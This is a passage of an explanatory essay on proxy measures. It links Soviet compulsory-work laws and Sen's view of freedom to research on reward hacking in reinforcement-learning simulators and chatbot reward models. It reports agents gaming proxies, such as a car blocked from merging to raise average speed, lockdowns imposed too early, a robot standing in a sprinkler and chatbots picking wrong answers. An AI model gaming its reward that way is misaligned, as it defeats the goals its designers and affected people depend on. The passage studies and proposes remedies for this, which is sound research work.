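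People who had moved into poor-quality jobs had a higher allostatic load than people who were still unemployed. Those who found work had been physically healthier at the start, so sicker people taking the bad jobs is unlikely to explain the difference. But nurses took the readings only at follow-up, so it isn't known how much each person's readings had changed, and the group that entered poor jobs was small. Several of the readings, including HbA1c and the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL, are surrogates of the kind discussed earlier and don't show that anyone became ill.

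Neither study recorded whether people had chosen their jobs freely, and neither was about sanctions. Together they make it doubtful that every job is better for a person's health than having no job. They don't show that unemployment is good for anyone. A bad job can also lead to a better one, which a follow-up of a year or two may miss.

### The duty to work in the Soviet Union

The Soviet constitution of 1936 made work a duty for every able-bodied citizen and repeated the principle that whoever doesn't work shall not eat. In June 1940 a decree made it a crime to leave a job without permission or to arrive more than 20 minutes late. Courts convicted millions of people before the government repealed these penalties in 1956.

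In May 1961 the Russian republic, the largest in the Soviet Union, issued a decree against people who avoided "socially useful work" and lived as "parasites". A court could send an offender to a remote area for two to five years, make him work there and confiscate property that he hadn't earned by labour. Taking a job only for appearances was no defence. The authorities used the decree against black-market traders, drunkards and beggars, but also against religious believers and writers they disliked.

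The best-known defendant was the poet Joseph Brodsky, whom a Leningrad court tried in February and March 1964, when he was 23. He had left school at 15 and held 13 jobs, including work in a factory, in a morgue and on geological expeditions, but by then he lived mainly on small fees for poems and translations. The judge asked who had enrolled him among the poets. Brodsky answered that nobody had, and asked who had enrolled him in the human race. She sentenced him to five years of exile with compulsory labour. He spent about 18 months on a state farm in the far north and was released in 1965, after protests in the Soviet Union and abroad. He won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1987.

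Neither an employment survey nor a satisfaction survey would have shown that Brodsky wasn't allowed to leave the village where he was sentenced to work. An employment survey that counted only approved jobs would have recorded his sentence as a success, because he went from having no approved job to working on a farm. A satisfaction survey might have done the same, since he later described his time in the village as one of the best periods of his life.

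Soviet employment was very high by international standards. In 1970 women made up 51 per cent of the state's workers and employees, and around nine in ten women of working age had a job or were studying. In the United States, about half of women aged 25 to 54 were in the labour force that year. The definitions differ, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

### The same job by choice or by command

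In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (1999) asks whether it would matter if a dictator could reproduce the outcome of a free market exactly, with everyone doing the same work and consuming the same goods as before. Most economic arguments for markets are about results, and by that standard the two arrangements are equally good. Sen thinks people under the dictator have still lost the freedom to decide for themselves where to work, what to produce and what to consume, which they had reason to value even if they would have made the same decisions.

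Amartya Sen distinguishes a "culmination outcome", which is only the final result, from a "comprehensive outcome", which includes how it came about. An employment rate is a culmination outcome. His historical evidence comes from slavery in the American South. Some economic historians have estimated that slaves' material consumption compared well with that of free farm labourers, yet slaves ran away. After abolition, planters failed to get freed people to return to gang labour even for much higher pay. Those who refused evidently cared about more than what they could consume.

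One can accept all this and still think that Soviet employment policy expanded many people's freedom. A woman born in a village in 1900 had few occupations to choose from and usually depended on her father or husband for money. Her granddaughter could become an engineer or a doctor (by the 1970s about 70 per cent of Soviet doctors were women), have a nursery place for her child, and earn her own wage without fearing unemployment. Sen gives this view some support in the same book, where he argues that paid work outside the home gives a woman more say within it, and that unemployment does damage that benefits can't make up for.

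The reply is right about the jobs, but it doesn't justify the decree. Education, nurseries and secure jobs added to what Sen would call the set of possible lives, but the duty to work removed some. The authorities seldom used the decree against married women who kept house, so it can explain very little of the growth in women's employment. Low wages probably explain more, because most families needed two incomes. That was also a form of pressure, and Soviet men still left most of the housework to women. A woman who wanted to stay at home with a small child for five years often couldn't afford to, even if the law allowed it.

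### Strength or method

The link between employment and freedom was already weak under placement targets, since a centre could raise its score without improving anyone's prospects. Sanctions seem to raise employment in most of the studies, but they also remove the option of waiting for a better offer, which is part of a person's freedom even if the job she takes turns out well. The net effect on freedom may still be positive for a claimant who would otherwise have been out of work for years, but it is probably negative for one who ends up in a bad job or stops looking. The 1961 decree clearly reversed the link, at least for the people it was used against, because their recorded employment rose as a result of losing the freedom to refuse work.

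That order fits the claim that stronger pressure does more damage, but the three cases differ in method as well as strength. The Swiss results compare two strengths of the same method. A warning lowered later earnings, while an actual benefit cut lowered both earnings and the length of the next job, so more pressure did more harm. Even the warning did harm, so the results show no harmless level of sanctions.

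By the late 1980s around four in five Swedish women of working age were in the labour force, not far below the Soviet figure, but Sweden had used different methods. Its government encouraged women to work through public childcare, parental leave, part-time work and separate taxation of husbands and wives, and women who stayed at home were not prosecuted. Separate taxation did put some pressure on couples by making it more expensive to live on one income. But high employment clearly doesn't require compulsion, which counts against an extremal explanation, as Estonia's exam results did. The loss of freedom in the Soviet Union came from the method used to raise employment, so the failure is mainly causal.

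Optimization strength still matters because a higher employment target leaves fewer ways to reach it. Childcare and better wages attract people who want to work and haven't been able to. As the employment rate rises, fewer of them are left, and the people still outside the labour force increasingly have a reason to stay there, such as illness, a dying parent or a book to write. In the invented pool of policies, the coercive one won only when the government searched for a score that ordinary policies could hardly reach. A government that aims for 80 per cent employment can leave alone the people who least want a job, but one that insists on 100 per cent has to employ them too, and it may not be able to afford a wage that would persuade them.

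## AI agents trained on health proxies in simulators

An AI agent trained on a simulated epidemic or patient can try thousands of policies, while a ministry can try only a handful and may wait years to learn what each one did. The agent's designers also write its goal as a formula, so they can calculate how far the agent falls short of it, which nobody can do for people's real freedom.

These agents are programs trained by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A lockdown agent might observe today's test results, tighten the rules by one step and receive a higher reward when fewer people are ill. It repeats this through many simulated epidemics, while a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every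 state. The policy is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a network with more parameters can represent more complicated rules. The designer chooses the reward, and training finds a policy that earns it. If the reward is only a proxy for the true objective, that policy may score well but do badly on the objective, which is called reward hacking.

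### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) systematically studied reward hacking, which was already commonly reported, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used simulators of road traffic with some self-driving cars, a COVID-19 epidemic and a patient with type 1 diabetes, along with the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine proxies, then scored the agents on a true reward not used in training.

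| Simulator | What was wrong with the proxy | True reward fell with larger networks? | Sudden change of behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
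| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They raised it mostly by making the agent's network 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulator. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five it fell abruptly, because the agent's behaviour changed once the network passed a certain size.

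In one of the traffic tasks, a self-driving car has to join a highway from a slip road, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let the car join, which slows the others slightly, whereas agents with larger networks stop it on the slip road. Suppose nine highway cars would travel at 30 metres a second if nobody joined them, and all ten would travel at 25 after the merge. Stopping the tenth car raises the average from 25 to 27 (9 × 30 ÷ 10), although its passengers never reach their destination. Employment programmes can raise their placement rates in a similar way by cream skimming.

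Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable without enlarging their networks. When traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When the lockdown agent received results from more tests, the proxy barely changed and the true reward fell slightly. Longer training on Riverraid first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one.

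The Riverraid agent trained on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. According to the table, this proxy did not fail with larger networks, but it did fail when training ran longer. A "No" in the table therefore means only that the proxy did not fail under one kind of optimization pressure.

Still, four proxies did survive it, and one of them looked unpromising. Pan and colleagues rewarded a Riverraid agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true reward, although players normally score by destroying enemies. Agents with larger networks steered better and lived longer, and so scored points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, where it survived without shooting.)

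Of the four proxies that included the right things but gave them the wrong weights, one failed, compared with four of the five that left something out, measured something else or covered only part of the road network. Nine proxies, all written by the experimenters, are too few to establish a rule. But the health, employment and education indicators resemble the group that did worse, because they leave out what people could have chosen.

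A positive correlation between proxy and true reward gave little protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of an agent, once early in training and once when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower in the trained agents but usually still high, even in some that were hacking the reward. It was negative only in the task that replaced commuting time with average speed. Proxies that correlated very highly with the true reward did not fail.

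These results support half of the hypothesis about optimization pressure, since stronger optimization turned some useful proxies into harmful ones, in four cases without much warning. They don't test the other half, that mild optimization mostly exploits noise, because the proxies were wrong by design rather than through random error.

### An early lockdown

The epidemic simulator models a population resembling that of Austin, Texas, and divides people into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. Each day the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections. Restrictions have five stages, and the agent can then tighten them by one stage, relax them by one or leave them unchanged.

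The proxy combined infections, as a measure of public health, with the severity of restrictions, as a measure of damage to the economy. The true reward also included a political cost. Agents with small networks waited longer before they tightened restrictions. Those with larger networks acted sooner and kept both average intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored well on every part of the proxy but badly on the true reward, because they imposed strict restrictions while hospitals still had few patients. Pan and colleagues suggest that people who see no sign of an epidemic may resist such restrictions, and perhaps even riot.

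Pan and colleagues' "political cost" doesn't measure freedom, because a government can lose popularity by protecting people's options or gain it by restricting an unpopular minority.

The early lockdown may even have left people freer, judging by the average level of restrictions. Suppose one agent imposes stage 4 for 20 days and then stage 1 for 80, while another waits and needs stage 4 for 50 days, followed by stage 1 for 50. The average stage is 1.6 under the early lockdown and 2.5 under the late one. The early lockdown also prevents some illness, which would itself limit what people can do. In this example, the true reward could fall even though people had more freedom.

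Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) later described the same task less favourably in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, reporting that an agent trained on the proxy keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. If those restrictions no longer prevent much illness, they would reduce people's freedom for little benefit, as well as being unpopular.

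Neither reward could reflect whether people accepted a rule or merely submitted to it, because in the simulator the stage of restrictions directly changes how people behave, whatever their reasons for obeying. The epidemic case is therefore good evidence that an agent will sacrifice something its reward omits, but weak evidence about what happens to freedom.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect such failures without using the true reward, by looking for unusual differences between each agent's actions and those of a smaller agent that people had judged acceptable. One of the researchers had labelled six of the 13 lockdown agents they tested as problematic. The best detector gave a problematic agent a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 88 per cent of the time, but another did so only 45 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The detector that did best on lockdowns was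 not the best on most of the traffic tasks, so someone who didn't already know which agents were bad would have trouble choosing a detector.

### Two versions of the insulin task

The insulin agent treats a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, who eats meals and wears a slightly inaccurate glucose monitor. Every five minutes, the agent chooses an insulin dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The simulator builds on one that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved.

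Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy, calculated with a standard formula that uses glucose readings to estimate the chance of a dangerous episode of low blood sugar. The true reward was the expected cost to a patient who has little money and wants the cheapest treatment. Their list of proxies gives the objective as minimizing health risk, but they scored the agents on cost. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk further and used more insulin to do it. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger agents' treatment cost more overall, so their extra insulin cost more than the visits they prevented would have.

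In this version the proxy worked as intended, because the patient's health risk went down, but she lost money. How much that loss matters depends on her circumstances. Someone with good insurance would hardly notice it, while someone who pays for her own insulin might have to give up part of her rent or food. Improving a health reading can therefore use up resources that a person needs for other parts of her life, even when it doesn't harm her health.

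Later studies reversed the roles of health and cost. In Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, and in work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the true reward is based on health risk and the proxy favours low spending. An agent trained on this proxy saves money on insulin, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The agent's situation resembles that of a clinic that has to meet a budget. The results show that strong optimization of a financial target can ruin health, but they are not evidence about optimizing a health reading.

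Neither version can show whether a treatment that improves glucose readings also harms the patient in some other way, a question the human trials of blood-sugar control left open. Both calculate health risk from the glucose readings, so a better reading counts as better health by definition, and even the "true" reward in the later studies is a surrogate. An episode in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' version lasts 20 days (5,760 five-minute steps), which is also far too short for kidney disease or blindness to develop.

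### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Pan and colleagues counted a failure whenever the true reward fell. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a more exact definition, partly because some rewards are too bad to count as proxies. If a designer rewards the exact opposite of the goal and the agent does harm, the agent has not hacked the reward.

One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that people use or could use. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimizes the proxy and ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy. An agent that improves only slightly on the base policy isn't reward hacking under this definition.

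"Correlated Proxies" tested its definition of reward hacking in several simulators, including simulators of traffic, epidemics and insulin dosing. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy every time, but agents that optimized the proxy without restraint always earned less true reward than the base policy. Those agents usually ended up in states that the base policy rarely reached, where the correlation broke down, which is the pattern of an extremal failure.

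In one small test, however, the failure was also causal. A robot had to water tomatoes, and its proxy gave extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. Standing there is metric manipulation, like dipping a thermometer in cold water. The base policy rarely stood there, so an unusual state can also be one in which an agent manipulates the metric.

If the trouble lies in unusual states, an agent should do better when it has to stay near familiar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy, a technique called regularization. The agent maximizes

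proxy reward − *λ* × √*χ*², with *λ* = *σ* × √(1 − *r*²),

where *r* is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the proxy there. The quantity *χ*² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. To calculate it, take the share of time that the new policy spends in each state, square it, divide by the base policy's share, add up the results and subtract 1.

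Suppose that the base policy keeps a patient's glucose in the healthy range 95 per cent of the time. For a new policy that manages 90 per cent,

*χ*² = 0.90²/0.95 + 0.10²/0.05 − 1 = 0.05.

For a policy that manages 50 per cent, *χ*² is 4.26. If *r* is 0.7, the penalties are 0.16*σ* and 1.47*σ*, so the agent will accept the larger departure only if it raises the proxy by about one and a half standard deviations. A better proxy has a higher *r* and so needs a smaller penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that whenever the gain in the proxy exceeds the penalty, the true reward is also higher than under the base policy, but they can't guarantee that such a gain exists.

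The penalty applies to the states an agent reaches. A more common method penalizes unusual actions, but it can fail when small changes add up. If an agent gives slightly less insulin than normal at every step, no single action is very unusual, but the patient's glucose eventually becomes dangerously high.

| How the agent was trained | True reward, epidemic | True reward, insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
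| Base policy, for comparison | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on unusual actions | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, penalty on unusual states | −10.2 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −2.7 | −43.4 |

*Medians of five training runs, from a 2025 revision of Laidlaw and colleagues' paper, using the best version of each penalty. Values closer to zero are better.*

Unrestrained optimization made the insulin patient's score more than eight times worse than the base policy's. Adding the penalty on unusual states reversed this and produced about 86 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In the epidemic, it produced only about 21 per cent. The best epidemic result came from a different measure of distance between states than the one in the formula, but the two measures' results differed by no more than the variation between runs. The penalty also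 helped the robot, which scored 5.9 under the base policy, 2.4 after optimization without a penalty and 9.2 with one. The method can therefore help even when nobody knows why the unusual states are bad.

These are the most encouraging results for limiting pressure on a health proxy, but the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by checking the true reward, which a government could not do. The formula for *λ* could avoid this, but it requires *r*, which nobody knows when the goal is freedom. The method also keeps the agent close to ordinary behaviour. In the epidemic simulation, the base policy imitated restrictions that governments had used, so an agent that stayed close to it would tend to repeat their mistakes.

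### Repairing the proxy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the proxy instead of restraining the agent. They assume that a proxy is often right about most situations and badly wrong about a few, and that comparing whole episodes can reveal those few. An agent first trains on the proxy, and someone then judges whether it or a reference policy behaved better. A second network learns a correction to the proxy from these judgments, the agent trains again on the corrected proxy, and the process repeats.

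The method discourages changes to the proxy when it already agrees with the judge's comparison of two episodes, and mainly lowers the worse episode's score when it disagrees. Suppose the proxy gives plans A, B, C and D scores of 10, 8, 5 and 3. The agent picks A, the reference policy picks C, and the judge prefers C. The correction lowers A's score to below 5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, so the agent moves to B. If B is the best plan, one comparison was enough. But if D is the best and the judge prefers B to C, the method may never find D, because the proxy already ranks B above C.

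A program rather than people judged the episodes. It based its answers on the true reward, with some random error, and gave 6,241 answers in each round of the epidemic task and 1,521 in each round of the insulin task. Human experts would be expensive and might be less consistent.

On average over three training runs, the repaired proxies led to better results than the reference policy in every simulator. By the end, they also matched or beat every rival method, including penalties of the kind Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. When new agents trained on the repaired proxies for longer, the true reward stayed the same or improved in the epidemic task but eventually fell in the insulin task.

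That fall matters for the hypothesis about pressure because the repair had corrected errors that agents found with a certain amount of training, and with longer training they presumably found others. A repaired proxy is safe only up to about the pressure at which it was tested, unless the comparison and correction continue as the pressure rises.

With human judges, the method could account for things no indicator records, such as how it felt to live through an early lockdown. But Sen's original complaint also applies to people's preferences, because someone who has adapted to having few options may not rate a policy lower for removing another.

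### Capability and flourishing as the objective

All these agents optimized something narrower than a good life. Two recent proposals would build human development into the model itself.

*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) describes a planned simulation of homelessness policy in Barcelona, where the number of people sleeping rough rose from 658 in 2008 to 1,063 in 2022. The simulation uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem, which lists the possible states, the actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The actions available to a person represent her capabilities, and the one she takes represents a functioning. Conversion factors, such as the law or a disability, determine which actions are available. Her needs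 and values determine the rewards, and therefore which available action she chooses.

Their worked example has two sick people, only one of whom is registered as a resident. Seeing a doctor leads to better health and a reward of +10, and going without leads to worse health and a reward of −10. The registered person could do either and chooses to see a doctor. The other values health just as much, but the law prevents him from seeing a doctor, so he gets sicker. If the registered person refused treatment, both would go untreated, much as Sen's fasting man and starving woman both go without food, but the model would still show that only the registered person had a choice. The agents' rewards in the other simulators could not represent that difference.

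The simulation would measure which actions each person can take, cannot take and chooses to take, and relate them to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, beginning with bodily health. It would also track housing, health, registration, public spending and discrimination. Reinforcement learning would determine how the simulated people behave. The researchers would compare policies by their effects on those people, without using an agent to search for the policy with the best capability score.

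Aguilera and colleagues present a plan and report no simulation results, so their measure hasn't been tested under even weak optimization. Under strong optimization it might well fail. An agent rewarded for the number of possible actions could add trivial ones, which is why Sen warned against judging a set of options by its size. The agent could also make treatment legal at a clinic that has no appointments available. The planned model could represent the shortage by giving an action less than a 100 per cent chance of success, but only if somebody had thought to include it. The possible actions in the model are based on its designers' beliefs about what people can do, and those beliefs can be wrong in the same way as any other proxy.

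In August 2026 Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, proposed adding human flourishing to the objectives of AI systems in general. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They would measure each with surveys and with administrative data such as rates of chronic illness, debt, volunteering and air quality. An AI system would then maximize

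*R* = *α*Π + *β*F,

where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, and *α* and *β* set the balance between them. They expect *β* to approach 1 if advanced AI makes goods abundant.

Most of these indicators record functionings, although a few, such as access to health care, come closer to capability. Ruan and colleagues want administrative data partly because surveys are too slow and expensive to keep up with companies adopting AI. But administrative data have the familiar problems. For example, Ruan and colleagues note that more sick leave may mean that workers are less healthy or that they find it easier to take time off.

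A weighted sum also lets gains in one dimension offset losses in another. With six equal weights, a system that raises financial well-being by 30 points and lowers relational well-being by 20 increases F by 10/6, or about 1.7 points. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues propose further conditions that an AI system must meet before anyone expands its use. No dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss, the result must hold under other reasonable weights, and the system must do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. In their hypothetical example, a company's AI system raises output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy and financial security. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding its use.

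They also propose a "return on flourishing", the change in F divided by the resources spent. As written, the formula only compares F before and after, so it would have credited the Camden programme with a fall in admissions that would have happened anyway. However, they also call for a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and their suggested pilot would provide one by introducing the system in some business units later than in others.

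Ruan and colleagues say that their framework is not a ready-made reward function. They haven't calibrated the weights, run a field trial or reported an experiment in which an agent optimized F, weakly or strongly. They cite a benchmark that scored the answers of 28 AI models on seven similar dimensions, but grading a model's answers is a much milder test than training an agent to maximize the grade. The thresholds would need a separate test, because an agent could still raise F by letting relationships decline to just above their threshold.

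## Language models trained against a learned score

Researchers wrote the simulated agents' reward formulas by hand. Nobody can write a formula for how good an answer is to any question a person might ask, so chatbot developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its predictions as the reward. A chatbot can easily produce thousands of answers to one question, so researchers can increase optimization against this proxy in small steps and measure the true objective at each one.

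### Reward models and KL divergence

The second model is a reward model, like the two that Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy tails. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then adjust the reward model until its scores predict those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

so A should win 73 per cent of the time if it leads by one point and 95 per cent if it leads by three. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this a compression of human values. Truthfulness, tone and safety all go into one number, and a valid proof and an invented argument can come out with the same score.

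Developers can use the scores for best-of-*n* selection among a chatbot's answers, or for reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. To compare amounts of pressure, researchers measure how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all answers of (new probability) × log(new probability ÷ old probability).

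Suppose a chatbot used to answer "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and now answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats.

For best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on *n*. Rank all possible answers from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best). An answer at rank *u* wins if the other *n* − 1 answers all rank below it, so best-of-*n* makes it *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning answers gives

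KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 10 this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and for *n* = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. A hundred times as much searching adds only about 4.5 nats. (Answers can tie or repeat, so *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the formula as an upper limit.)

### A model in place of human judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements, made on GPT-3 models that are now several generations old. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot against a small model's score, the proxy, and used the gold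 model's score as the true objective.

One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", the correct answer. Among 100 answers, the highest-scoring one was about a tornado, and among 30,000 it was about a pothole. The gold score fell from 0.48 for the sponge to −0.34 for the tornado, then rose to 0.55 for the pothole, so the gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one. The gold model is also a proxy for human judgement, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture any gap between the gold model's scores and human judgement.

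### Where the true score peaks

Single questions give erratic results like these, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting score to 0. The gold score *R* was then close to

*R* = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d* × (*α* − *β* × log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *α* and *β* are positive numbers fitted to the data, separately for each method. In both curves *α* drives the early gains, and *β* determines how soon they turn into losses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to *n* = 60,000. This is good evidence that they hadn't simply found a curve to fit their existing data.

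The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the other curve peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the best-of-*n* peak is at *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers. The gold score is 1.25 at the peak and still 1.16 at 60,000 answers. It falls to 0 only at 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers. Best-of-*n* selection can therefore go far past the peak and still do better than no selection.

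Larger reward models had a smaller *β* for both methods, so their scores stayed reliable under stronger optimization. In the invented example, halving *β* doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

Pan and colleagues found that simulated agents with larger networks often did more damage, but making the chatbot larger had less effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Their 6-billion-parameter chatbot reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, though they tried only these two sizes. One explanation they consider is that a larger chatbot better imitates the human-written answers it started from but doesn't search any harder for a high score.

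Reinforcement learning made the chatbot diverge much further from the original model than best-of-*n* did for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Divergence is therefore a good measure of optimization pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

### Matching the curves to the four failures

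Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to interpret the curves. As in the selection model, if the only problem were normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, but more slowly. They therefore interpreted the gap between *α* and the steeper slope of the proxy score as regressional failure. Such noise can't explain a fall in the gold score, so they attributed *β* mostly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, because that was true of the answers people compared, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

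Long answers may also score well only because informative answers tend to be long. Gao and colleagues call this causal failure and expect it to look much like noise in their data. This agrees with Garrabrant's point about selection, at least for best-of-*n*, which picks one answer without changing any. Gao and colleagues left out adversarial failure because they thought their models weren't capable of it, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

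The experiment shows that something other than simple noise was involved, but the division between *α* and *β* is an interpretation. A fall could also occur within the familiar range of answers if the reward model's errors were largest for bad answers, as Kwa and colleagues later suggested.

The interpretation leads to a useful prediction about collecting new human judgements during training. If developers split reinforcement learning into *k* equal rounds and train a fresh reward model before each, the final gold score should rise by *β* × *d* × log *k*. The *α* term doesn't change, so on this account renewing a proxy can postpone the fall but can't remove the ordinary shortfall. Gao and colleagues assumed that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round, and they didn't test the prediction.

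### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *c* and KL),

where *c* is the number of comparisons. The KL part follows from the bell curve. If true scores are normally distributed, no method can raise their average by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. That limit is 1.67 at 1.40 nats and 3.44 at 5.91 nats, and someone who could see the true scores would gain 1.54 with best-of-10 and 3.24 with best-of-1,000, which is close to it.

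Extra data brings small returns because the attainable gain depends on log *c*. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *c* but raises the attainable gain by only about 41 per cent. Ten times as much data also justifies at most about ten times as many answers in best-of-*n*.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the predicted curve, even when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. Their theory sets a ceiling on the gain but doesn't explain why the true score falls. Their judge was again an AI model, and they didn't test the law by training a chatbot with reinforcement learning.

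A KL limit can fail when scores have heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that can give more weight to answers whose probability has increased many-fold. In the paper's experiments, this kept the proxy and gold scores in better agreement than a KL limit did.

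### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall outside language models, in many small artificial environments such as grids with a cliff along one edge. They drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, then blended the two to make proxies that ranged from nearly the same as the true reward to unrelated to it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the proxies and counts even tiny falls, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, but it does show that a fall is common and not inevitable.

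They explain this geometrically, treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are how much time it spends on each action in each state. The feasible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving in the proxy's direction through the interior raises both rewards. Once the policy reaches a side, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward.

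A hypothetical school shows this in two dimensions. Pupils have ten hours a week for discussion and test drill. An hour of discussion adds 2 points to learning and 1 point to the test score, while an hour of drill adds 1 point to learning and 2 points to the test score. The school starts with one hour of drill and raises the test score by the steepest route, adding two hours of drill for every hour of discussion.

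| Hours of discussion | Hours of drill | Test score | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Learning rises until the timetable is full. After that, the school can raise the test score only by replacing discussion with drill, so learning falls even though the value of each activity hasn't changed.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. The rule requires an upper bound, *θ*, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy drops below sin *θ* times the gain on an unobstructed path. In the school, the true angle is 37 degrees (sine 0.6). Once the timetable is full, the test score rises at 0.32 times its original rate, which is less than 0.6, so the school should stop at three hours of discussion and seven of drill. If it had wrongly believed the angle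 was at most 10 degrees (sine 0.17), it would have continued.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it often stops while the actual reward is still rising, because it is designed for the worst true reward within the angle. Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

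### KL penalties and quantilizers

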